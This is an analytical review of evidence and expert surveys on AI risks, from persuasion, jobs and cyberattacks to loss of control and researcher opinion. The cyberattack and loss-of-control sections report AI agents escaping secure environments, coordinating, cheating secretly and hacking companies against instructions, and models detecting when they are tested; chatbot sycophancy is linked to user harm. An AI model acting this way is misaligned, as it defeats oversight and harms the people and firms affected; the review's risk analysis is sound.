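AI can change people's minds in experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this on nearly 77,000 people in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues report that conversations with AI shifted the participants' views on policy by about 12 percentage points. In a study of propaganda, AI-written articles moved readers by 21 points, roughly as much as real covert propaganda written by people, which moved them by 23.

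The two panels differ most in how they apply such results to real life. Bengio and colleagues found that real-world manipulation was documented but not yet widespread. AI companies that investigated influence campaigns on their systems found little sign that people had shared the content widely. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated, though this figure leaves out AI content that nobody recognised. Bengio and colleagues point out that writing propaganda is cheap compared with getting people to see it, and that voters hear competing views.

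The United Nations report gives a more alarming account. In one experiment it cites, a model optimised for persuasion shifted opposition voters by up to 25 points. Researchers also found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024. The report describes "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced" by deepfakes of candidates.

That claim is stronger than the examples the panel gives. The most dramatic example is from Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election because of digital interference. But the evidence in the report is that a platform reportedly showed test accounts one candidate's content several times more often than a rival's, which the platform disputed. A biased recommendation algorithm would be a serious problem, but a different one from a deepfake. The panel notes that experts disagree about whether such cases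 involved AI-enabled interference. Nobody has shown how many votes a deepfake changed, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure that reliably after an election.

### Vulnerable chatbot users

OpenAI's data suggest that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania. Bengio and colleagues put this at roughly 490,000 people, based on 700 million weekly users. ChatGPT has since approached a billion weekly users, so the same rate would now mean nearly 700,000 people.

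A number this large shows that many people in crisis talk to chatbots, but not that the chatbots caused the crisis. Some people in any group of 700 million will have psychosis, and people who are already unwell may use chatbots more. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness, though they cite research suggesting chatbots might amplify delusions in already vulnerable people.

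The United Nations report puts more weight on individual tragedies. It links sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users, to "documented deaths". One was that of a 14-year-old boy who had told a companion chatbot about his severe distress. According to his mother's testimony to Congress, the chatbot stayed in character and did not suggest professional help or alert an adult. The panel also cites research that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions, and reports that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship.

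The deaths are documented, but the chatbots' part in them is still an allegation in the court cases the panel describes. Both reports also cite studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, and Bengio and colleagues found that specialist ones can bring small to moderate improvements in managing depression. The strongest case for safeguards is that a product used by so many people in crisis should respond properly to them, and there is good evidence that some products have failed to. That case doesn't require proof that chatbots make healthy people ill.

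### Labour: who is losing work, and will they find more?

By one estimate, AI could affect about 60% of jobs in rich economies and 40% in emerging ones. Economists call these jobs "exposed", meaning AI can do or help with some of their tasks. An exposed worker might be laid off, get a pay rise, or spend less time on paperwork.

The best employment data seem to conflict. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), whose study the United Nations report cites, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to less exposed work. This does not mean that 15% of them lost their jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that AI had almost no effect on employment, hours or wages in Denmark.

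The panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the two studies are a poor test of it, because one covers young workers in exposed occupations and the other covers workers more generally. Bengio and colleagues cite a national US study that, like the Danish one, found no relationship between AI and overall employment. They also report that employment among older workers in exposed American jobs held steady or rose.

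Both kinds of result can be true in one country. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people, 100 of them in their early twenties. Over two years, employers cut 15 of the young workers' jobs and hire 15 older people. Total employment has not changed, but there are fewer jobs for new graduates.

It is also unclear how much of the fall among young workers was caused by AI. Most studies measure whether AI could do a job's tasks, because there is little data on who uses it at work. Employers' explanations are not reliable either. The United Nations report warns of "AI washing", including in the current layoffs that companies attribute to AI. A company that is short of money may prefer to say it is becoming more efficient.

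Economists disagree even more about the long-run net effect. Optimists argue that when AI makes workers more productive, firms can sell more and the economy creates new kinds of work. History supports this view, since about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. Earlier waves of automation caused years of hardship for displaced workers, but many workers later saw strong wage growth.

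Pessimists reply that earlier machines always left people plenty of tasks that machines could not do. If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly everything, employers could give the new tasks to AI as well. In one full-automation scenario in the United Nations report, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. Workers' share of income falls from around 60% towards zero once AI does more than about 80% of tasks. A conservative forecast, by contrast, is that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years.

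Between these extremes, the effect on workers depends largely on which parts of a job AI takes over. If it does the expert parts, more people can do the job, so employment tends to rise and pay to fall. If it does the easy parts, the remaining work demands more skill, so pay tends to rise and employment to fall, according to research that Bengio and colleagues describe. The second pattern would be bad for beginners, who usually start with the easy parts. American data on young workers fit this pattern but don't prove that AI is responsible.

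The panels give different explanations for why economists disagree. Bengio and colleagues trace many of the disputes to different assumptions about how capable AI will eventually become. The United Nations report cites a large forecasting exercise on productivity growth by 2030, in which most of the disagreement remained even when experts assumed the same AI progress, mainly because they differed over how labour markets would absorb it. The explanations are compatible, since one concerns the long run and the other the next few years. Together they suggest that better AI models alone won't resolve the disagreement soon. Economists also need better data on hiring, wages and the actual use of AI, and the panel wants developers to give national statistics offices more access.

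Concern has since grown. In July 2026, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported on an open letter calling for action on possible near-term economic disruption. The letter shows that people are worried, but it is not evidence that jobs have been lost.

### Cyberattacks

By the end of 2025 there was strong evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks. One AI developer reported that attackers had used its models to do 80–90% of the work in an intrusion. But Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether AI had made attacks more frequent or severe overall, partly because better detection also increases the number of attacks on record. They also noted that nobody had reported a real attack carried out by AI from start to finish.

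Those findings are now out of date. The United Nations report gives 83% as the best score on a test of AI agents' ability to reproduce known software flaws, up from 23% a year earlier. Anthropic's Mythos model helped Firefox's developers fix 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Then, in the summer, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Bengio told the Security Council that the agents had acted "against instructions".

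It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The Firefox fixes made users safer, but an attacker with the same model could have found and exploited the same holes. Bengio and colleagues write that attackers have one advantage because a criminal can simply try a tool, while a hospital or power company needs to know that a security tool is reliable before installing it. Defenders, however, may get the best models first. The developers of the most capable cybersecurity models at first restricted them to selected organisations so that defenders could find and repair flaws.

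### Biological misuse: how much does AI add?

Neither panel describes an attack in which AI helped someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The panels' evidence comes from tests of AI systems' knowledge and of how much the systems help people. More of it concerns biological weapons than chemical ones.

In one study, an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. The dispute is over how much AI adds to what a non-expert could already do with an internet connection. Researchers call this difference "uplift". They measure it by giving two groups the same task, one with the internet alone and the other with the internet and AI, and comparing the results.

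Early uplift studies found no effect or a small one, usually not statistically significant. These results are only weakly reassuring, because a small study can miss a large effect. If 2 of 20 people succeed without AI and 4 of 20 with it, AI may have doubled the success rate, but the difference could easily be chance. Bengio and colleagues note that the studies had few participants, who may not have been representative, and tested models that are now outdated.

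A later study by Anthropic found that models without safeguards gave people substantial help. But researchers can't legally or safely have volunteers make a weapon, so they use stand-in tasks, and critics can reasonably doubt that success at those would carry over to making a real weapon. An industry group had paid for another study, but its results were not available when Bengio and colleagues finished their report.

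Sceptics say that a lack of information was never the main obstacle, because someone who wants to make a weapon also needs equipment, materials and practical skill, which a chatbot can't provide. To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose a project has a planning stage and a practical stage, and AI raises a non-expert's chance of completing the planning stage from 10% to 60%. If the chance of completing the practical stage stays at 1%, the chance of completing both rises from 0.1% to 0.6%.

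A sceptic can point out that the project still fails more than 99 times in 100, while a more worried expert can reply that the danger has grown sixfold and that a single success could kill a great many people. The worried expert may also dispute the fixed 1%, because AI systems can now supply some of the practical know-how that people used to learn only in a laboratory. The two could disagree about how the practical stage will change even if they accept all the measurements so far.

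Experts also disagree about whom AI helps most. If it mainly saves time for people who already have the training, researchers who test novices are studying the wrong group. The number of people who could cause harm might then barely change, but those few would work faster.

The safeguards that companies added in 2025 don't establish that their models were dangerous. OpenAI called its own a "precautionary approach", taken without "definitive evidence" that its models had crossed the danger threshold. That seems sensible when a mistake could do so much harm. Five months after Bengio and colleagues published, the UN panel still could not say how much AI adds to the risk.

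### Loss of control

In 2026, the kind of evidence changed more for loss of control than for any other risk. At the start of the year, almost all of it came from laboratories. Bengio and colleagues explained that a loss of control would require AI systems that could undermine human control, tended to do so, and were in a setting that gave them the opportunity. They found early signs of these abilities, including models that could tell when they were being tested. But agents still failed at long tasks and often could not recover from basic errors.

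By July, the United Nations report described growing evidence that agents violate their instructions. The summer's attacks then provided a clear real-world example. Hiscott and colleagues reported that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and cooperating before they broke into Hugging Face.

The hidden cheating that Bengio described to the Security Council is strong evidence that AI systems disobey and mislead people outside artificial experiments. But the incidents fall well short of a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent can cheat on a test, even by breaking into another company, without being able to survive a determined effort to shut it down. Some experts see the attacks as an early form of a problem that will grow as AI improves. Others, such as Tucker and colleagues, mainly blame the company's poor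 security.

The case that AI could cause a catastrophe therefore still rests on an argument about future systems. As Bengio said in July, science cannot rule out catastrophic harm. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely the harm is.

### The evidence compared

The last column of the table shows whether experts broadly agree that a harm or danger exists (the fact) and on how large it is (the size). They don't agree on the size of any of these risks, including those with many known victims.

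| Risk | Best evidence | Strength | What experts agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Surveys of victims, counts of images | Strong | The fact |
| Fraud | Documented cases | Strong that it happens, weak on losses | The fact |
| Discrimination | Studies of particular systems | Moderate in the panels' reports | The fact |
| Unequal performance across languages | Measured errors | Strong on errors, weak on resulting injuries | The fact |
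| Persuasion and disinformation | Large experiments | Strong in experiments, weak in elections | The fact in experiments; neither in elections |
| Harm to vulnerable chatbot users | Individual cases, company data | Strong that some chatbots respond badly, weak on causing illness | The fact of bad responses; neither on illness |
| Job loss | Employment data | Moderate for young workers, weak for the whole economy | Neither, for the net effect |
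| Cyberattacks | Documented attacks | Strong that attackers use AI, weak on total damage | The fact |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Tests of knowledge and stand-in tasks | Moderate that AI helps, no known attack | The fact of some help |
| Loss of control | Agents' break-ins, arguments about future systems | Strong on disobedience, weak on catastrophe | The fact of disobedience; neither on catastrophe |

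## What do AI researchers say when they are surveyed?

AI researchers have many different worries, mostly about what people will do with AI. Few name human extinction as their greatest worry, but in a 2023 survey, roughly two in five put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Both results can be correct because the surveyors asked different questions, though people sometimes use one result to refute the other.

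### What worries researchers most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 people to take a survey about AI. The team picked them at random from people who had written AI papers posted since 2020 on arXiv, a website where scientists share work before formal publication. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses. The team believes this is the largest survey of AI researchers so far.

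Respondents answered the survey between 20 June and 22 July 2024, though some of the results came out in 2025 and the paper in March 2026. They answered before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, and before AI agents were in wide use. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China, and the survey was available only in English.

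One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers by hand into about 50 topics, giving some answers two or three. These are some of the results:

| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
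| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

The 3.4% for existential risk represents about 126 people. The figure depends partly on how finely the team divided the topics. Adding alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment would raise it to as much as 12%, more than malicious use. But a fair comparison would also combine misinformation, jobs, bias, privacy, inequality and concentration of power, for a total of as much as 32%. Either way, most researchers named something other than losing control of AI.

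The two most common topics are the vaguest. The team defined misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, but their example is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds more like malicious use. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people described a specific use. A researcher who wrote "misuse" might have been thinking of students cheating on essays or of terrorists making a virus. So about a fifth of the answers can't be assigned to either social harms or extreme misuse.

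Researchers' worries varied with what they expected from AI. Among those who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of other researchers. In that group, 2% named hype, compared with 10% of the others. Women were about twice as likely as men to name bias.

### Researchers and the public

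O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers some questions from surveys of the British public in 2023. The researchers were far more positive about AI's benefits than the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public.

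Researchers and the public agreed much more about harms. Given a list of possible negative effects, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and reduced social interaction among researchers.

The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, though the team found no substantial differences between the British researchers and the rest. The comparison is still good evidence against the idea that ordinary people fear AI only because they don't understand it. Researchers may agree with the public partly because they read the same news. Someone who designs image-recognition software, for example, has no special knowledge of how disinformation affects an election.

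People can be both enthusiastic and worried about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

### A survey that asked for probabilities

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed authors from six leading conferences and journals in October 2023. It received 2,778 responses, a response rate of about 15%. Half of the respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

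Many went higher. Roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%, as Severin Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe.)

The survey also found that 86% of respondents thought AI-assisted false information, such as deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The share was 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and 71% for worsening economic inequality. The Decoder, a news site, reported that respondents saw disruption to the labour market as less of a risk than disinformation or mass manipulation, and that 70% wanted research on reducing AI's risks to have a higher priority.

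O'Donovan and colleagues criticise this survey for treating researchers as if they could foresee the future, and point out that its organisers focus on existential risk. They argue that asking for a probability hides researchers' uncertainty and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. Scientific American also objected to how the survey framed the extinction question.

The criticism about forecasting is strong. Training in machine learning doesn't teach anyone to estimate the probability of human extinction, and the answers changed with the wording of the question. Some respondents, chosen at random, estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI in general. Others estimated the probability that it would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median answer was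 5% for the first and 10% for the second.

Answers about timing also depended on how the question was worded. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines would be able to do every job. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, but of doing every job only by 2116. A 5% median therefore shows that many researchers did not dismiss the danger, but it is a poor measure of its size.

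The complaint about other kinds of risk is less convincing, because the survey covered disinformation, authoritarian control and inequality as well as extinction. Disinformation came at or near the top in both surveys when researchers could choose or rate several harms.

### How 3% and 40% can both be right

The UCL survey recorded only each person's greatest worry. If 40 of 100 researchers give a catastrophe more than a 10% chance and three of them name it, the other 37 are more worried about something else. Even if extinction were the second-greatest worry of all 100, nobody would name it.

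Only 1.1% of the written answers in the UCL survey were about training data, the text and images that companies use to build their models. But when the team asked about it directly, more than 65% of researchers wanted companies to get explicit permission from creators or let them opt out. The 1.1% therefore doesn't mean that researchers are indifferent to the issue, and the same caution applies to the 3% for existential risk.

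The UCL question better shows what is on researchers' minds, since nobody suggested an answer to them. The AI Impacts question is more useful for finding out whether they take a particular danger seriously, but it also collects numbers from people who may never have thought about the subject, and some of them will pick a round figure such as 5% or 10%.

O'Donovan and colleagues overstate their finding when they write that only 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks. A person can worry most about misinformation and still want governments to spend more on preventing a less likely disaster. They also advise policymakers to address harms that already concern people rather than speculate about future ones. That may be good advice, but a count of people's greatest worries doesn't show which harms policy can reduce.

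### Have researchers changed their minds?

More recent results suggest growing unease about the speed of AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that over half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the UCL survey two years earlier, four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said that it should (Tech Brew, 2025).

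The questions were different, since someone can reject "as quickly as possible" and be happy with the current speed. But anyone who wants AI to slow down should reject "as quickly as possible", so probably no more than 40% of the UCL respondents wanted a slowdown in 2024. If the two groups of researchers were comparable, support for a slowdown has grown by more than ten percentage points.

The two surveys are hard to compare. The later question was about frontier AI rather than AI in general, and a researcher might want medical AI to advance quickly while the most capable models wait. The surveys may also have reached different kinds of people. The newer result is good evidence that support for slowing down extends well beyond a few campaigners, but it doesn't show how far opinion has moved. It also doesn't separate people who want an extra month of testing from people who want a ban, since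 "slowing or stopping" covers both.

The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 may reflect a change of opinion, but nobody had asked the same employees about the same statement in 2024. Repeating a question is a better way to measure change. AI Impacts did this in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents' forecast for human-level AI moved by about a year between the first two surveys, then came forward by 13 years in the 2023 survey, the year after ChatGPT appeared. The panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* answers questions every month.

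### The researchers who didn't reply

In all these surveys, only a small minority of the people contacted replied. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 people in the analysis were only 4.3% of those invited. A large sample reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct for differences between the people who reply and those who don't.

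Nobody knows the direction of such a difference. People who fear a catastrophe may be more willing to answer questions about risk, or they may ignore a survey that seems to be about bias and privacy. The table shows how much this could matter if people with a certain answer were twice as likely, or half as likely, to reply as everyone else. The middle row uses the figure of roughly 40% from the 2023 survey, and the last row is a hypothetical survey with an even split.

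| Result among those who replied | True share if they were twice as likely to reply | True share if they were half as likely to reply |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% name existential risk | 2% | 7% |
| 40% give catastrophe over 10% | 25% | 57% |
| 50% want to slow or stop | 33% | 67% |

We can be fairly confident that few researchers name existential risk first and that many give it a substantial probability, though "many" could mean a quarter or more than half. Claims about what a majority of researchers want are much less reliable, because a modest difference in who replies could turn a majority into a minority.

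### Why researchers disagree

Field ran his own survey to find the beliefs behind the disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. He found two clusters of opinion. One group thought of AI as a tool that would have no goals of its own and that somebody could always turn off. The other expected advanced AI to behave more like an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself.

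About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that catastrophic risks from advanced AI were generally overstated. These figures add up to about 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them held both views.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. He asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system would seek things like self-preservation because they help with almost any final goal. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) He also asked about scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with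 scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned, but the link was weak in places. Knowing about instrumental convergence, for example, had a correlation of only 0.23 with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated. The direction of cause is unclear, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, and some respondents worked in the field. A sceptic could also point out that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts.

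Field tested whether information changes people's minds by randomly assigning participants one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments. But only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 for each one, and people can learn only a little about the subject from a few minutes with an excerpt.

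The groups also disagreed about whether existing methods could produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at science than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.6 and academics averaged 2.4. There were only about ten safety researchers, so the exact numbers mean little, but the difference makes sense. Someone who thinks current methods won't get close to AGI has less reason to worry about it now, even if they accept every argument about what AGI might do.

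For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, people said it would amplify the other risks, since AI that speeds up AI research could make every dangerous capability arrive sooner. In 17, they feared that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

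Those 20 people were 80% of the participants, but 80% of AI researchers may not share their view. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and others through workshops and professional contacts. They also looked for critics, but most AI researchers don't write papers on either subject. Field and colleagues don't claim to have found a consensus in the field. The interviews are more useful for understanding participants' reasons than for estimating how many researchers agree with them.

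Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path from coding assistants to systems that do AI research on their own. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with an idea that changes a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance.

The participants had several explanations for this divide. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Their leaders encouraged them to discuss AI that improves itself, while an academic who raised the subject risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Academics had seen decades of broken promises about AI. Sceptics noted that companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers acknowledged that strong believers tend to leave universities to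 join them. Company researchers may be more worried because they know more, because worried researchers are more likely to join companies, or both.

This divide is easy to miss in larger surveys. Karanam found that about the same share of respondents in industry and academia named existential risk. But the UCL survey's industry group included all kinds of firms, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. The UCL respondents who worked in firms were more likely than the others to say the public worries too much about AI.

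The people Field and colleagues interviewed were also split on red lines. One forecaster said that a limit has to be concrete to be enforceable, but the more concrete it is, the less closely it matches the danger. For instance, a government could ban models that exceed a certain score on a coding test, but the score might have little to do with whether AI can improve itself. Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, such as requiring companies to report how much of their AI research they have automated.

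## Do specialists agree on how likely and how severe each risk is?

Specialists mostly agree on who is exposed to AI risks and who should address them, but not on how likely the worst outcomes are. In a study of 24 risks, experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 was above 20% for two of them, though individual estimates varied widely. Another panel put the chance of a much deadlier catastrophe by the same year at 0.3%. These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups were estimating very different events.

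### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues, a team based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries from September to November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Of the 826 people they invited directly or on a colleague's recommendation, 163 took part. The rest came through professional networks or signed up through a public form. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work experience or three substantial publications. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they included risk specialists from financial firms, government policymakers and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company.

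The experts rated the 24 kinds of risk in the taxonomy that Slattery and colleagues built from published lists. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who was sure that fraud would do "severe" harm could put all 100 points on that level, while one with no idea could put 20 on each.

They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody adds new safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts also rated who is most vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. Before the second and third rounds, they saw everyone's answers and anonymous comments and could change their own ratings. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds.

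Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. This kept out some uninformed guesses, but it meant different people judged different risks. 120 people claimed expertise in dangerous AI capabilities and only 34 in environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

The team declared a consensus only when at least 90% of answers on a five-point scale fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. (A supplement to the paper gives the second figure as 50%.) They applied this rule to vulnerability and responsibility. They reported averages for severity, because the rule doesn't suit answers that are each spread over several levels. So the study's best-known result, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, is an average of opinions and not a consensus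 under the team's rule.

### What counted as a catastrophe

The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm. Three of them are shown here, in shortened form, from the version that MIT FutureTech published.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
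| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

This study counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused any one kind of harm on a large enough scale, such as killing over a million people or costing $100 billion, so a catastrophe might kill nobody. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions" and mentioned the financial alternative only further down.

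The wording also made the financial threshold easier to reach than it looks. The question covered harm from each risk "over the next 5 years" and did not require the harm to come from a single event. One expert commented that pragmatic measures would struggle to keep the cost of AI discrimination under $20 billion a year. Over five years, that comes to $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic on this scale even without a single disaster. Another expert on discrimination divided the points between "substantial" and "severe" and left none for "catastrophic". The two experts may have expected similar outcomes despite their different ratings.

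Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after people testing the survey found it too low, since some of the risks already do that much damage every year. The change left the scale with no level for a loss of $50 billion. They also concede that harms on the same level may not be equally bad. For example, few people would consider a permanent global dictatorship comparable to a loss of $100 billion.

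### Which risks came out on top

These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. The percentages are average estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2030, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
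| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The top risks include both social harms and extreme risks. Power centralisation and false information are social harms. Weapons and cyberattacks are extreme misuse, and dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, could lead to either misuse or loss of control. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which developers release unsafe systems, doesn't fit any of these groups. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

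The order of the five means very little. Their severity scores differ by only 0.05, and the confidence intervals, which show how much the averages might have changed with a different sample of experts, all overlap.

The ranking also uses average severity, not the chance of catastrophe. A risk that is certain to do severe harm scores 4, and so does one that is equally likely to do substantial or catastrophic harm. False information made the top five although AI misalignment, meaning AI that acts in conflict with human goals, had a higher chance of catastrophe, at about 17%. Axios was therefore wrong to present the five as the most likely risks.

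Even with mitigations, the experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The last three are social harms. The experts' comments suggest they thought such harms would be hard to prevent partly because data centres will go on using energy and the companies that build AI are well placed to keep its benefits.

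That result is only suggestive. Environmental harm had the fewest specialists of any risk, and the experts may have imagined quite different policies because the team described "pragmatic mitigations" in only one sentence. The related claim that all 24 risks stayed above 5% is even less certain. One of the 24 is the mistreatment of AI systems, a harm that the scale did not cover, and experts' comments showed that they struggled to rate it.

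The estimates cannot be combined as if the risks were unrelated, because the categories overlap and one event could count under several of them. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were unrelated, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If all the estimates were about the same event, the combined chance would be no more than about 21.5%, the highest single estimate. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined chance, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

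They do argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable" and require action. That argument depends heavily on what "catastrophe" means. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, so it would count as a certain catastrophe on the study's scale. Governments manage it with mandatory licences, speed limits and crash tests. This supports the case for some mandatory rules on AI but doesn't show how strict they should be.

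### Where the experts agreed and where they split

The experts agreed most about who is in danger. They rated AI users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and the companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable. Among industries, they thought information, finance and national security were the most exposed.

The experts also largely agreed on who is responsible. For nearly every risk, the median expert gave one of the two highest responsibility ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to the governments and other bodies that make the rules. The public got low to moderate ratings. Some experts disagreed, including one who compared AI to a knife and argued that holding manufacturers responsible for knife crime would only lead to blunt knives.

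This agreement was concentrated at the ends of the scale. Where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met the test for consensus, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of that difference is arithmetic, because a median of 5 out of 5 means that at least half the experts answered 5, which is already close to the 60% needed for consensus. The median can be 3 even if far fewer than half chose 3.

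The experts agreed on responsibility, but to agree on a response they would also have to agree on which measures would work, and nobody asked them about that.

Experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes when rating severity. Saeri and colleagues report that typical ratings clustered around "substantial" harm, while experts differed sharply on the probability of a catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, two of which are in the top five.

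The confidence intervals show roughly how far apart the experts were. If all 120 people with expertise in dangerous capabilities gave an estimate, an interval of 16.9% to 26.4% implies a standard deviation (the typical distance of an answer from the average) of about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the average itself. Since no estimate can be below zero, the answers must have been lopsided, with many low ones and some very high ones.

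For example, if 90 people had answered 6% and the other 30 had answered 68%, the average would be 21.5% and the confidence interval would be almost the same as the real one, but the median would be 6%. The real answers were surely more varied, but the typical expert probably gave a figure well below the one that made the headlines.

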